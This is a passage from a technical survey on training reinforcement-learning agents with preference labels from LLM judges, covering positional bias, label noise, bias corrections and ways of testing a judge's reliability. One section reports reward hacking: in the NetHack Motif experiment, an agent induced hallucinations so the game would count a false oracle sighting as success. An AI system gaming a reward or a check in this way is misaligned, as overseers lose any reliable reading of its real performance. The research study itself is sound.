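Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is P − y, so surprising labels have the most influence. When the model predicts a with 95% confidence, the slope is 19 times as steep for a label of b as for a label of a. This lets the model correct its mistakes, but it also gives wrong labels a lot of influence.

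Single-action comparisons raise two further problems. First, the labels don't record how much better one action is than the other, so the model can estimate this only from how often the labels on similar pairs conflict. If the judge prefers "right" to "up" every time, the gap between their fitted scores keeps growing until the designer stops the training or penalises large scores. Second, when both actions always start from the same state, adding a constant to every score in that state changes none of the predictions. The scores can still rank the actions in each state, but an agent that adds them up over a route may favour states whose constant happens to be high.

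### Adding position to the formula

*DIAL* adds a constant for positional bias to this formula, here written κ and negative for a judge that favours the second option:

P(first preferred) = σ(r(first) − r(second) + κ)

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) fits this formula to fifteen judges comparing answers to factual questions. Its estimates of κ range from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. A judge with a κ of −2.40 chooses the second of two equally good answers 92% of the time.

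The constant κ depends on the task and prompt as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a κ of +0.05 in this test, but −2.35 when *BayesJudge* estimated it on summaries. A designer therefore can't rely on a bias estimate made with a different task or prompt.

Suppose one option is truly better by 1, and the program lists it first in half of the comparisons. The table shows what a reward model learns if it ignores the order.

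| κ | Better option wins when first | Better option wins when second | Average | Difference learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| −0.57 | 61% | 83% | 72% | 0.93 |
| −2.35 | 21% | 97% | 59% | 0.35 |

The bias acts as noise here, shrinking the difference without reversing it, so enough labels will still reveal the better option. Large differences shrink proportionally less. With κ at −2.35, a true difference of 3 shrinks to 1.56, while three separate differences of 1 shrink to a total of 1.04. No single set of scores can match both figures, which illustrates a general result in *DIAL* about averaging over the two orders. When the agent also receives a reward from the environment, the shrinkage gives the judge's part less weight.

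The result is much worse if the program always shows the newer attempt second. With κ at −0.57, the judge picks the newer of two equally good attempts 64% of the time, and the reward model learns to score newer attempts 0.57 higher. With κ at −2.35, a newer attempt that is actually worse by 1 scores 1.35 higher than the older one. The reward model has no information about when an attempt took place, so it attributes the advantage to whatever distinguishes the new attempts from the old ones, perhaps a detour the agent has recently picked up. The agent then takes the detour more often. Collecting more labels makes the scores more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

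*DIAL* gives an exact condition for separating κ from real quality. If every comparison puts an old attempt before a new one, the labels fit "the new attempts are better" and "the judge favours whichever attempt comes second" equally well. Asking about even one pair in both orders is enough in principle to distinguish these explanations, because the true difference in quality is the same both times. *DIAL* tested this on three human preference datasets, with 95% of the pairs shown to the judges in only one order. Pooling the judges' answers without regard to order made predictions of human choices markedly worse, while a model with a position term for each judge stayed stable.

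### Learning NetHack from a judge's opinions

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) showed early on how well an agent could learn from such rewards in NetHack, a dungeon game. Llama 2 70B compared pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and could prefer either one or neither, so it did not need to understand the game's controls. Klissarov and colleagues collected the labels once, fitted a reward model to them, and trained an agent on its scores.

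An agent trained only on the judge's preferences got a higher game score than an agent trained on the game score itself, and an agent trained on both rewards did better still. In tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained with the judge's reward made clear progress, while agents without it never succeeded. Using larger versions of Llama 2 as the judge produced more successful agents.

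Klissarov and colleagues had to adjust these rewards. They set low scores to zero to remove noise, and reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game, because an agent might otherwise keep triggering the same high-scoring message.

In the hardest task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon. It succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It waited for a certain monster, killed it, and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster until it hallucinated that the monster was the oracle, which the game counted as success. An agent trained on the game's reward alone didn't learn this trick. With the judge's reward, the agent had learned to survive long enough to exploit the flaw in the game's reward. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the judge's prompt without changing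 its meaning much, the agent learned to go down and look for the real oracle.

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) compares language models as players and as judges in web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. GPT-4o was the player, with elaborate prompts. For the judge role, a smaller open model judged pairs of observations, and a separate agent trained on the resulting reward. The trained agents matched GPT-4o on the web tasks and clearly beat it on the other three.

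The comparison favours the judge in one respect, because the trained agents had a great deal of practice and GPT-4o had none. But Klissarov and colleagues also trained a language model to act, with similar amounts of computation and practice, and found this much less efficient than training an agent on a judge's reward.

Results in an 8-by-8 version of Door Key help explain why such rewards work. The environment gives a reward only at the goal, but the judge's reward also rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. The agent learned in a fraction of the time. In Wordle, the learned reward correlated almost perfectly with the value function of a near-optimal policy, which gives the total future reward expected from each state. Such a reward gives the agent immediate feedback on whether it is getting closer to the goal.

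A judge helps an agent much less when it can't interpret the task correctly. In one MetaWorld task, sweeping an object into a hole, agents trained on the judge's reward succeeded only 15% of the time. Results improved greatly after the judge was trained on about 100 captioned images. In a NetHack experiment where the prompt included an instruction to explore, agents performed very poorly when the labels were gathered before training. The agent did well only when the judge labelled new behaviour during training and the reward model took a sequence of observations as input.

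### Pairs that are too alike

Early in training, an agent's attempts are mostly failures, and the judge has to compare them with one another. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting problem "query ambiguity". In one of its examples, a robot arm has to press a button. The arm drifts upwards in one attempt and moves a little to the left and back in the other, and neither attempt makes progress. A program with access to the task's true reward can still tell which attempt is better, but a person would struggle to do so.

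Tu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge in MetaWorld. Its labels agreed with the true reward only 58.2% of the time, and the agent performed poorly throughout training. When they discarded the pairs that failed a swap test, accuracy rose to 64.8% and the agent improved, but it still didn't solve the task. Labeling those pairs as ties instead worked less well.

The other remedy is to create easier pairs. The judge takes the better of two attempts and writes an improved version as a list of coordinates, and the program records this version as the winner. The improved version doesn't have to be physically possible, because the reward model scores one state at a time. The reward model can learn that positions near the button are good without learning that the arm can jump there.

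With this addition, label accuracy reached 72.3%. The judge and its instructions for comparing attempts were the same, so most of the gain probably came from pairs that were easier to judge. As the agent improves, its attempts differ more clearly, so the judge labels them more accurately and the agent improves further. On several tasks, the finished agents succeeded at least as often as agents trained on labels from the true reward. Low accuracy at the start of training therefore doesn't rule out a good result, but the agent has to get past the early stage, when nearly every pair is ambiguous.

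### Gaits and a backflip

*LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4o mini, this time to train four-legged robots and robot hands in simulation. The judge compared five pairs of attempts at a time, using raw numbers such as the robot's speed, height and foot contacts. It could label two attempts equal or impossible to compare. The agent's reward was the environment's reward plus a reward learned from the judge's preferences.

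Their loss allows for bad labels. It assumes that the judge answers at random 15% of the time, and replaces P with

P′ = 0.85 × P + 0.15 × 0.5

P′ can't exceed 0.925 even when the reward model's predicted probability is 1, which limits the loss from a single contrary label. The model assumes that 15% of answers are random. Since random answers are right half the time, this implies that at least 92.5% of the labels are correct when the better attempt is clear. GPT-4o mini was far less accurate than that in MetaWorld, though the tasks and prompts were different.

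Training on the preferences changed how the robot moved. With a prompt for quick steps, a robot set to walk at 1.5 metres per second took 4.54 steps per second, compared with 2.78 for a robot trained on the environment's reward alone. With a prompt for slow steps, the preference-trained robot took 1.67. Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward function as code, produced a smaller difference, with 3.06 steps per second for quick and 2.38 for slow. In three tasks for robot hands, training on the preferences raised success rates from 91–96% to 97–99%.

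The most striking result was a full backflip by a simulated Unitree Go2 robot trained with the judge's preferences. Training on the environment's reward alone gave an average maximum rotation of 49 degrees, and Eureka gave 53. Those two methods fell short even with the help that all three received. Jian and colleagues first taught the robot to jump, started some attempts in mid-air, and made the robot lighter during training.

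The backflip also depended on fresh labels. A reward model trained on an agent's early attempts can give the wrong rewards once the agent becomes more skilled. When the reward model learned from a sample of all past attempts instead of the latest ones, the robot rotated only 40 degrees. With a version that scored each moment without any history, it rotated 57 degrees. In a task where robot hands pour from a kettle, both versions improved at first and then dropped to about 20% success.

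### Saying less when the judge is unsure

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, designed a reward that fades when the judge contradicts itself. The judge compares two consecutive states, several times if necessary. A model then gives each state a score, and the agent's reward is the change in score from one state to the next:

reward at step t = score(t) − score(t − 1)

For an isolated pair of states, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the difference between their scores equals the log odds that the judge prefers the later state. If the reward is this difference and the judge prefers the later state in nine answers out of ten, the agent receives log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for reaching it. The reward is about 0.4 for six answers out of ten and 0 for five. The usual method instead rewards the agent with the score itself, which may be high or low even where the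 judge is guessing.

Over a whole attempt, the changes in score add up to the last score minus the first, so an agent earns nothing by walking in circles. But without discounting, a slow route to the goal earns as much as a fast one, so Lin and colleagues add a discount or a small penalty for each step to encourage speed.

The table gives accuracy on 1,000 pairs from each of three grid worlds, which have zero, one and two locked doors. It lists the accuracy of the judge's labels first, then that of the score model fitted to them.

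| Judge | No lock | One lock | Two locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69% / 77% | 54% / 55% | 58% / 66% |
| Mixtral | 76% / 89% | 65% / 74% | 60% / 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93% / 98% | 89% / 97% | 90% / 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% | 99% / 99% |

The score models are at least as accurate as the labels they were trained on. A model that fits thousands of pairs at once can't easily reproduce isolated mistakes, because the labels on neighbouring pairs contradict them. But with one answer per pair, agents trained on labels from Mixtral or Llama 3 8B failed to learn the grids with locks. With five answers per pair from Mixtral, agents learned faster and earned higher rewards.

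Lin and colleagues also added random errors to correct labels in the grid with two locks. When the labels were only 60% accurate, using ten answers per pair raised the agent's reward from zero to nearly the best possible. Voting within each pair explains only part of this improvement, because ten independent answers at 60% accuracy have a correct majority just 63% of the time, a tie 20%, and a wrong majority 17%. Fitting one model to all the pairs must explain much of the rest.

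A real judge's errors may not be independent. When Shaik and colleagues repeated a question with the two actions in the same order, none of the verdicts changed, so ten such answers carry no more information than one. Repeating a question helps only when the judge's verdict varies between repeats.

The method also can't make up for a badly chosen question. Lin and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forwards by asking the judge to compare the robot's speed in consecutive states. The weaker judges rewarded going faster even when the aim was steady forward movement, and the usual method beat the new one.

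Positional bias could matter here too, because one printed prompt shows the earlier state first and asks whether the change to the later one is good. A judge that says "yes" too readily would favour the later state. This bias cancels out if the agent can move back and forth between the two states, because the pairs then come up in both directions, but not if the change happens in only one direction, such as a robot falling over.

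Later work has focused on noise that varies from pair to pair. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that annotators rarely misjudge a clear failure to follow instructions but make many errors in subtler cases. A single noise rate for all pairs, like LAPP's 15%, doesn't capture this variation, so *CleanRM* uses a few clean labels to learn where the noise is. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) changes the loss so that a reward model trained on noisy labels should give the same scores as one trained on clean labels.

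*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) explains that a reward model can memorise wrong labels, and that training an agent with it then makes the damage worse, because the agent searches for behaviour that the reward model overrates. In UltraFeedback, a collection labelled by a language model, the paper counts 6% of the 97,816 pairs as noisy.

### Correcting the judge with a few trusted labels

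More comparisons can reveal a position bias, but not every other bias. If a judge prefers attempts with more tool calls, the extra calls may be useful, or the judge may simply be biased toward them. Xu and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't distinguish these explanations. When each item has its own quality score, those scores can absorb any bonus for a feature without changing any prediction. In their tests with wordy answers, 26 times as many comparisons gave no extra information about the bonus.

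A statistical correction for a feature such as wordiness depends on an assumption, usually that the feature is unrelated to quality. Xu and colleagues built a test where this was true. Llama 3.1 8B identified 50% of the five best answers without a correction for wordiness and 82% with it. On a collection of summaries where longer ones were better, the same kind of correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

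They propose applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule never accepted a harmful correction in their tests, but even with 40 labels it accepted only 59% of the useful ones. Another option is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, since any preference between them must be due to length. A designer could do the same by describing one trajectory to the judge at two levels of detail.

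Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, estimate the judge's error directly. People label a small set of pairs, and the judge labels the same set. The corrected loss is

loss on the judge's many labels − (loss on the judge's labels for the small set − loss on the human labels for the small set)

The part in brackets estimates how much the judge's bias distorts the loss. The same correction works for a simple proportion. For example, if a judge prefers the longer attempt in 70% of 10,000 pairs, a smaller set that people have also judged can be used to correct that figure. If the judge prefers the longer attempt in 68% of the smaller set and people prefer it in 50%, the difference is 18 points, so the corrected figure is 70 − 18 = 52%. The smaller set limits how precise this figure can be.

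The method assumes that the human labels represent the preferences the designer cares about and that both sets cover the same tasks. The attempts may come from different agents, but the designer must then weight the small set to resemble the large one. If each attempt in a pair is of a kind four times as common in the large set as in the small one, the pair gets a weight of 16. A few pairs can then dominate the correction, and the correction can't cover behaviour that never appears in the small set. Xia and colleagues tested their methods on text, where the results were close to those of training only on clean labels. For an agent in a small simulator, computed optimal actions could replace the human labels.

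*DIAL* instead looks for a ranking that several judges share. Estimating 20 quality scores from human comparisons alone leaves 19 unknowns. If human preferences follow the shared ranking, the only unknown is its scale, so far fewer human labels are needed. If the preferences don't follow it, more labels won't remove the mismatch, so *DIAL* can shift weight from the judges to the human data.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that a judge may look unbiased on a random sample of pairs because its errors cancel, but that they may no longer cancel when a program selects the pairs that look most informative. Their method models human preferences and the judge's deviations from them together, then sends the judge the pairs that reveal the most about human preferences after allowing for those deviations. They use a separate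 set of human labels to anchor the estimate.

On Chatbot Arena conversations with 17 judges, Du and colleagues' method reduced the estimated loss from acting on the learned reward by 29.1%, compared with a similar method that ignored the judges' deviations from human preferences when choosing pairs. The theory assumes that human preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model and that the designer has a good description of how the judge deviates from them. Du and colleagues show that a poor description can make their method worse than the simpler one.

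### How accurate do the labels have to be?

If the judge's errors are random, their effect on the agent depends mostly on how many labels the designer can collect. To get the right majority about 95% of the time, a designer needs 3 independent votes if each is 90% accurate, 9 if each is 75% accurate, and about 65 if each is 60% accurate, while no number is enough at 50%. The votes don't have to concern the same pair of actions, since a reward model can combine evidence from similar pairs.

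Systematic errors don't shrink in this way. Suppose a judge labels 90% of pairs correctly, and all its mistakes come from preferring attempts that repeat a tool call. Its labels are far more accurate than Lin and colleagues' 60%. But as the labels accumulate, a reward model trained on them will more reliably score repeated calls as good, and the agent will make more of them. Pairs with repeated calls then become more common, so the judge's accuracy falls as training goes on.

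Swapping the order removes positional bias, but not a preference for longer attempts or the effect of a misread map. A designer choosing between two judges should therefore look at what each judge's wrong answers have in common, as well as how many there are. Lin and colleagues' experiment with artificial errors would be easy to repeat to test the effect of such patterns, by training one agent on labels with scattered mistakes and another on labels with the same number of mistakes, all favouring the same kind of detour.

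## How is the reliability of a judge tested?

Testers can check whether a judge gives the same answer when an identical prompt is repeated, whether it picks the same action when the two options swap places, and whether that action is actually the faster one. The first two checks are easy to run because they don't require knowing the correct answers, but a judge can pass both and still be wrong every time.

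In Cliff Walking, for example, a judge that wrongly counts the rows from the bottom will prefer "up" to "down" in row 1, although the goal is in row 3. Suppose a researcher asks this judge to compare the two actions in all 12 cells of row 1, where "down" is always correct, and presents them in both orders.

| Judge | Same answer to an identical prompt | Same action after a swap | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
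| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "FIRST" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Reads the rows upside down | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads the grid correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Strong models also make consistent mistakes of this kind. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance exam questions and calculations based on financial tables. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options or translating the text, and measured how much the answers agreed. About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent. Requiring perfect consistency only reduced the share of all answers that were both consistent and wrong from 5.24% to 5.05%.

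Consistent answers were still more likely to be correct. By the paper's counts, 6% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the inconsistent ones. Discarding the inconsistent answers would have left 90% of all answers and cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The exact figures may not apply to comparisons of two actions, because the models were answering questions.

A judge that scores more consistently can still be less accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models scored written responses three times each. Llama 3 8B had an exact consistency of 97.3% and Qwen2.5 7B 92.3%, but Qwen's scores followed human ratings more closely. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for Qwen and 0.03 for Llama.

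### Stability, consistency and fairness

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) defined measures of how a judge's verdicts change when a comparison is repeated or the order of the answers is swapped. Their paper, *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, shares only its main title with Soumik's. They collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The judges compared answers from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a set of software development tasks.

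Repetition stability is the share of answers that match the judge's most common answer to the same prompt, averaged over prompts:

RS = (1/N) × Σ (m_j / n_j)

Here N is the number of prompts, n_j is how many times the judge saw prompt j, and m_j is how many times it gave its most common answer to that prompt. If the judge answers "FIRST" to a prompt four times out of five, that prompt contributes 0.8.

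The lowest plausible score is well above zero. Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times. A judge that picks between two options at random, with equal probability, would give three matching answers a quarter of the time and two matching answers otherwise, for an average score of 0.75.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same option in both orders:

PC = consistent pairs / valid pairs

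Preference fairness shows which way the inconsistent pairs lean. Let p be the share of valid pairs on which the judge leans towards whichever option comes first, and r the share on which it leans towards whichever comes second. The raw score is

r × r/(p + r) − p × p/(p + r)

which Shi and colleagues then rescale to run from −1 to 1. With two options the formula is simpler than it looks, because (r² − p²)/(p + r) equals r − p. So PF = r − p. A judge that keeps its preference on 60 of 100 pairs, picks the first option twice on 30 and picks the second twice on 10 has a PC of 0.60 and a PF of −0.20. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in PF, so it is of little use without PC beside it.

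When every pair has a correct answer, PF also equals the judge's accuracy when the correct option is second minus its accuracy when the correct option is first. This is because the judge gets a flipped pair right only when the correct option is in the position it favours. With the two swapped numbers corrected, Li and Zhong's ALFWorld figures therefore give a PF of about −0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B.

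The table shows six of the 15 judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench RS | MT-Bench PC | MT-Bench PF | DevBench RS | DevBench PC | DevBench PF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
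| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The stronger judges almost always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated, but changed it on roughly a fifth of pairs when the order was swapped, so random variation can't explain most of those changes. Which position a judge favoured depended on the task as well as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position overall on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench. Llama 3.1 8B was nearly balanced on MT-Bench, favoured the second answer on DevBench, and strongly favoured the first action in ALFWorld. A judge's positional bias on written answers is therefore a poor guide to its bias on actions.

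Llama 3.1 8B had a stability of 0.75 on MT-Bench, the score expected from random guessing. A quarter of its answers on that benchmark were unusable, which may have lowered this figure.

Prompt length had little effect on position bias, but the gap in quality between the two answers had a large effect. Shi and colleagues measured this gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and judges were more consistent when it was wide. Part of this relationship comes from how the gap is calculated. The win rate is based on the judges' own verdicts and counts a flipped pair as half a win for each side, so a judge that flips on every pair produces a gap of zero even if one answer is far better. Brocai and Becker found the same pattern when they used human ratings to measure the gap, which is better evidence that the pattern is real.

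Consistency is also a poor way to choose between judges. On the school reading passages, GPT-5.4-nano kept its preference on 78% of pairs and GPT-5.4-mini on 80%, but the correlation with the teachers' ranking was 0.69 for nano's final ranking and 0.83 for mini's.

### What happens to the flip rate when ties are allowed

Zarei and colleagues showed each of their four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, the flip rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, depending also on where the article stood in the prompt. Once a judge may answer "Equal", each pair has four possible outcomes:

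- a consistent winner (C), where the judge picks the same summary both times
- a reversal (B), where it picks the same position both times
- a tie in one order (U), where it answers "Equal" once and names a winner once
- a tie in both orders (T)

For N pairs, the reversal rate is B/N, and the total disagreement between orders is (B + U)/N. Order consistency is (C + T)/N. Winner coverage, the share of pairs for which the judge gives a usable preference, is C/N.

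GPT-5-mini's results with the article first show how much depends on the choice of rate.

| Outcome | Must pick a winner | May answer "Equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent winner | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Reversal | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| Tie in one order | not possible | 26.4% |
| Tie in both orders | not possible | 12.6% |

Allowing ties cut the reversal rate by more than half, but total disagreement rose from 27% to 39% because many verdicts changed between "Equal" and a winner. The same answers give a reversal rate of 21% if the reversals are divided only by the pairs on which the judge named a winner both times.

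A tie in both orders counts towards order consistency but doesn't identify the faster action, so a test should report all four outcomes.

The judge's reasoning effort also affects how often it declares a tie. On identical pairs, GPT-OSS-120b answered "Equal" 12.7% of the time with low effort and 2.3% with high effort, with one run at each setting.

Some researchers also check for cycles, in which a judge prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles in sets of three summaries where the judge picked the same winner for every pair when the order was swapped. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, so these preferences were nearly always coherent, though they could still be wrong.

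### How much of a flip is noise

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a judge may give different answers to the same prompt. If a researcher presents the two actions once in each order and the judge's preference changes, either the order or this randomness could be responsible.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's majority verdict (a repetition stability of 0.864). For the median pair, only 4% to 6% differed, but for 8 of the 29 pairs, more than 20% did. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, which the judges rated 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so verdicts should vary less when one answer is clearly better.

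Two single runs would disagree with each other more than 13.6% of the time, on somewhere between 14% and about 24% of pairs, because either run might depart from the majority. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the average departure from the majority to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The 13.6% would include any positional bias as well as noise, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers from trial to trial. The study's finding of a first-position bias in GPT-4o-mini is doubtful because answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini itself. The judge's preference for A on 72% of the pairs could therefore be a bias towards its own answers, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

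To separate noise from order, a researcher has to repeat each prompt with the order fixed. Let p1 be the probability that the judge prefers "right" to "up" when "right" comes first, and p2 the probability when it comes second. Two independent calls in opposite orders give different preferences with probability

p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1)

Two calls in the same order differ with probability 2p1(1 − p1) or 2p2(1 − p2), and the average of these is

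p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (p1 − p2)². If order has no effect, a swap changes the preference as often as a repeat does, so only changes beyond the repeat rate are evidence of positional bias. For example, with p1 at 0.9 and p2 at 0.7, the judge changes its answer on 34% of swaps and 30% of repeats.

For this comparison, Zarei and colleagues ran identical prompts three times on 50 of their articles. The table covers the version in which the summaries came before the article and the judge had to pick a winner. The last column is the midpoint of the swap range minus the repeat figure.

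| Judge | Changed on an identical prompt | Flipped after a swap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% | about 44 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% | about 28 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% | about 32 points |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% | about 8 points |

Noise accounts for almost none of GPT-4o-mini's flips but more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's. On the full set of articles, GPT-OSS-120b chose the summary shown first in both orders for 11% of pairs and the one shown second in both orders for 12%, an even split like noise would produce. A researcher who ran only the swap test would have overstated GPT-OSS-120b's positional bias.

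*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) applies the same reasoning to every change in a judge's design, reporting each effect as the disagreement beyond what plain reruns produce. It also cites a study in which four judges, rerun ten times at temperature zero, changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts, mostly on close calls. Shaik and colleagues' judges changed none of their verdicts on repeats, so noise has to be measured for each setup.

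Majority voting reduces noise, though slowly for difficult pairs. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 votes matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time on average, but even 50 votes did not reach that level on the most variable pairs.

### Measuring the strength of a lean

*BayesJudge* uses both orders to separate a judge's opinion of two options from its preference for a position. Let θ stand for the strength of the judge's preference for option A, and β for its lean towards whichever option comes first. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

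- 2θ + 2β when A comes first
- 2θ − 2β when B comes first

Adding the two log-odds and dividing by 4 gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives β. Suppose a judge chooses "right" over "up" 88% of the time when "right" comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are about 2 and 0, so θ and β are both about 0.5. Without the positional bias, the judge would choose "right" about 73% of the time. Testing only the order with "right" first would give θ + β, but not the two values separately.

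The three real judges in *BayesJudge* all leaned towards the second summary, but by very different amounts. Based on each judge's estimated β, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would pick the second of two equally good summaries 55% of the time (β = −0.11), GPT-4o-mini 76% (−0.57) and Claude Haiku 4.5 99% (−2.35). DeepSeek's estimate is close enough to zero that the model may have no lean. The method also detected a lean towards the first summary in a simulated judge built to have one. GPT-4o, a real model, leaned towards the first answer on both of Shi and colleagues' benchmarks.

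A β must be doubled to compare it with the κ in *DIAL*'s formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's β of −2.35 on summaries therefore corresponds to a κ of −4.7, even further from the +0.05 that Xu and colleagues measured on factual questions.

### Where the correct answers come from

A computed optimum is the strongest basis for testing judgments of speed. Given the task's rules and the time assigned to each action, it shows which action is better and by how much, without relying on any judge's opinion. It is available only for tasks that a program can search or solve. It can also be unfair to a judge that has less information than the program, as in ALFWorld, where the judge can't see inside closed cupboards. A high score on a small grid also doesn't show that the judge will do well in a real kitchen.

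Sometimes a researcher can run both options instead. In *Rehearse* (2026), a judge predicts which of two changes to an AI experiment will work, and the prediction is then checked against the experiment's results. A judge that saw the reasons for each change but no history was right in 79.5% of the cases where its verdict stayed the same after the two changes swapped positions. Running both options is possible in more cases than computing an optimum, but if luck affects the outcome, a single run of each may favour the worse option.

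Researchers can create a comparison with a known answer by deliberately damaging a copy of a trajectory, which takes little effort even when the trajectory is long. They can also choose the fault, so the test shows which faults a judge notices, as Mohammadi's repeated lookups did. But the answer is right only if the damage made the attempt worse, and removing a step can make an attempt faster. Artificial faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so a high score doesn't establish that a judge can compare two undamaged attempts.

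Human labels can cover things that no program can measure, such as whether an agent was polite or a kitchen was left tidy. But people disagree, so a judge's measured agreement with humans depends on who does the labelling. *BayesJudge* used ratings of summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. A model fitted to the human labels alone predicted a held-out crowdworker's choices 69% of the time and a held-out expert's 44%. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts lowered the crowdworker figure to 42% and raised the expert figure to 65%.

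People may also judge something other than what the designer wants to know. Brocai and Becker point out that teachers' opinions of how easy a text is to understand don't measure how well students understand it. Similarly, a person's opinion of which route looks faster is weaker evidence than a count of the steps.

A panel of models is the weakest of these sources because it shows only that the models agree. Agreement does help separate easy pairs from hard ones. In Shi and colleagues' test, at least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict on more than half of the MT-Bench items, and those items were less prone to positional bias. But models can also agree on wrong answers. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 items, when about 45 would be expected if their errors were independent. Some questions are harder for every judge, which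 may explain much of the overlap, but a panel fails on those questions whatever the cause.

### A test for pairs of actions

The following procedure suits a task with a computed optimum, where every pair has one faster action.

1. Collect states from the kinds of agent the judge will assess, including poor ones. Record how many steps each action wastes as well as which action is better, so that the results can show whether the judge misses large differences or only small ones.

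2. Show every pair in both orders.

3. Send each prompt at least twice in each order, with the same settings. That takes four calls per pair, though a random subset of pairs is enough to estimate the noise. Subtract the average rate of change on repeats from the flip rate before blaming the order.

4. Count malformed answers separately, and give accuracy both with and without them. In Shi and colleagues' results, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a position consistency of 0.92 on DevBench, the highest of any judge, but 96% of its answers were unusable.

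5. Report accuracy with the faster action first and with it second. Then give the share of pairs on which the judge was right in both orders, wrong in both, or flipped. Pairs that are wrong in both orders deserve a close reading, because they are the ones that repeats and swaps can't catch.

6. Compare the judge with answers that need no understanding. For yes/no questions, that means always saying "no", which scores about 75% in ALFWorld. For pairs, a useful rival is a fixed rule such as "prefer moving forward", since such a rule passes both the repeat test and the swap test.

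7. If only the verdicts that survive a swap will become labels, report their accuracy together with the share of pairs they cover. In *Rehearse*, this filter reduced the spread between runs from 5.1 points to 1.7, but left the order-sensitive pairs without a verdict.

Every accuracy figure also needs a confidence interval. For n independent pairs and an accuracy of a, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

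With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way when accuracy is near 50%, and about 2 points when accuracy is 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, and repeats of the same prompts don't count as additional pairs.

Pairs from the same state are not independent, because a judge that misreads the map will get many of them wrong. The effective number of pairs is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of pairs, m is the number of pairs per state and ρ is the correlation between results within a state. If 1,000 pairs come from 100 states, 10 from each, and ρ is 0.2, they count as about 357 independent pairs, and the margin of error for an accuracy near 50% grows from 3 percentage points to 5. Drawing one pair from each of 1,000 states avoids the problem.

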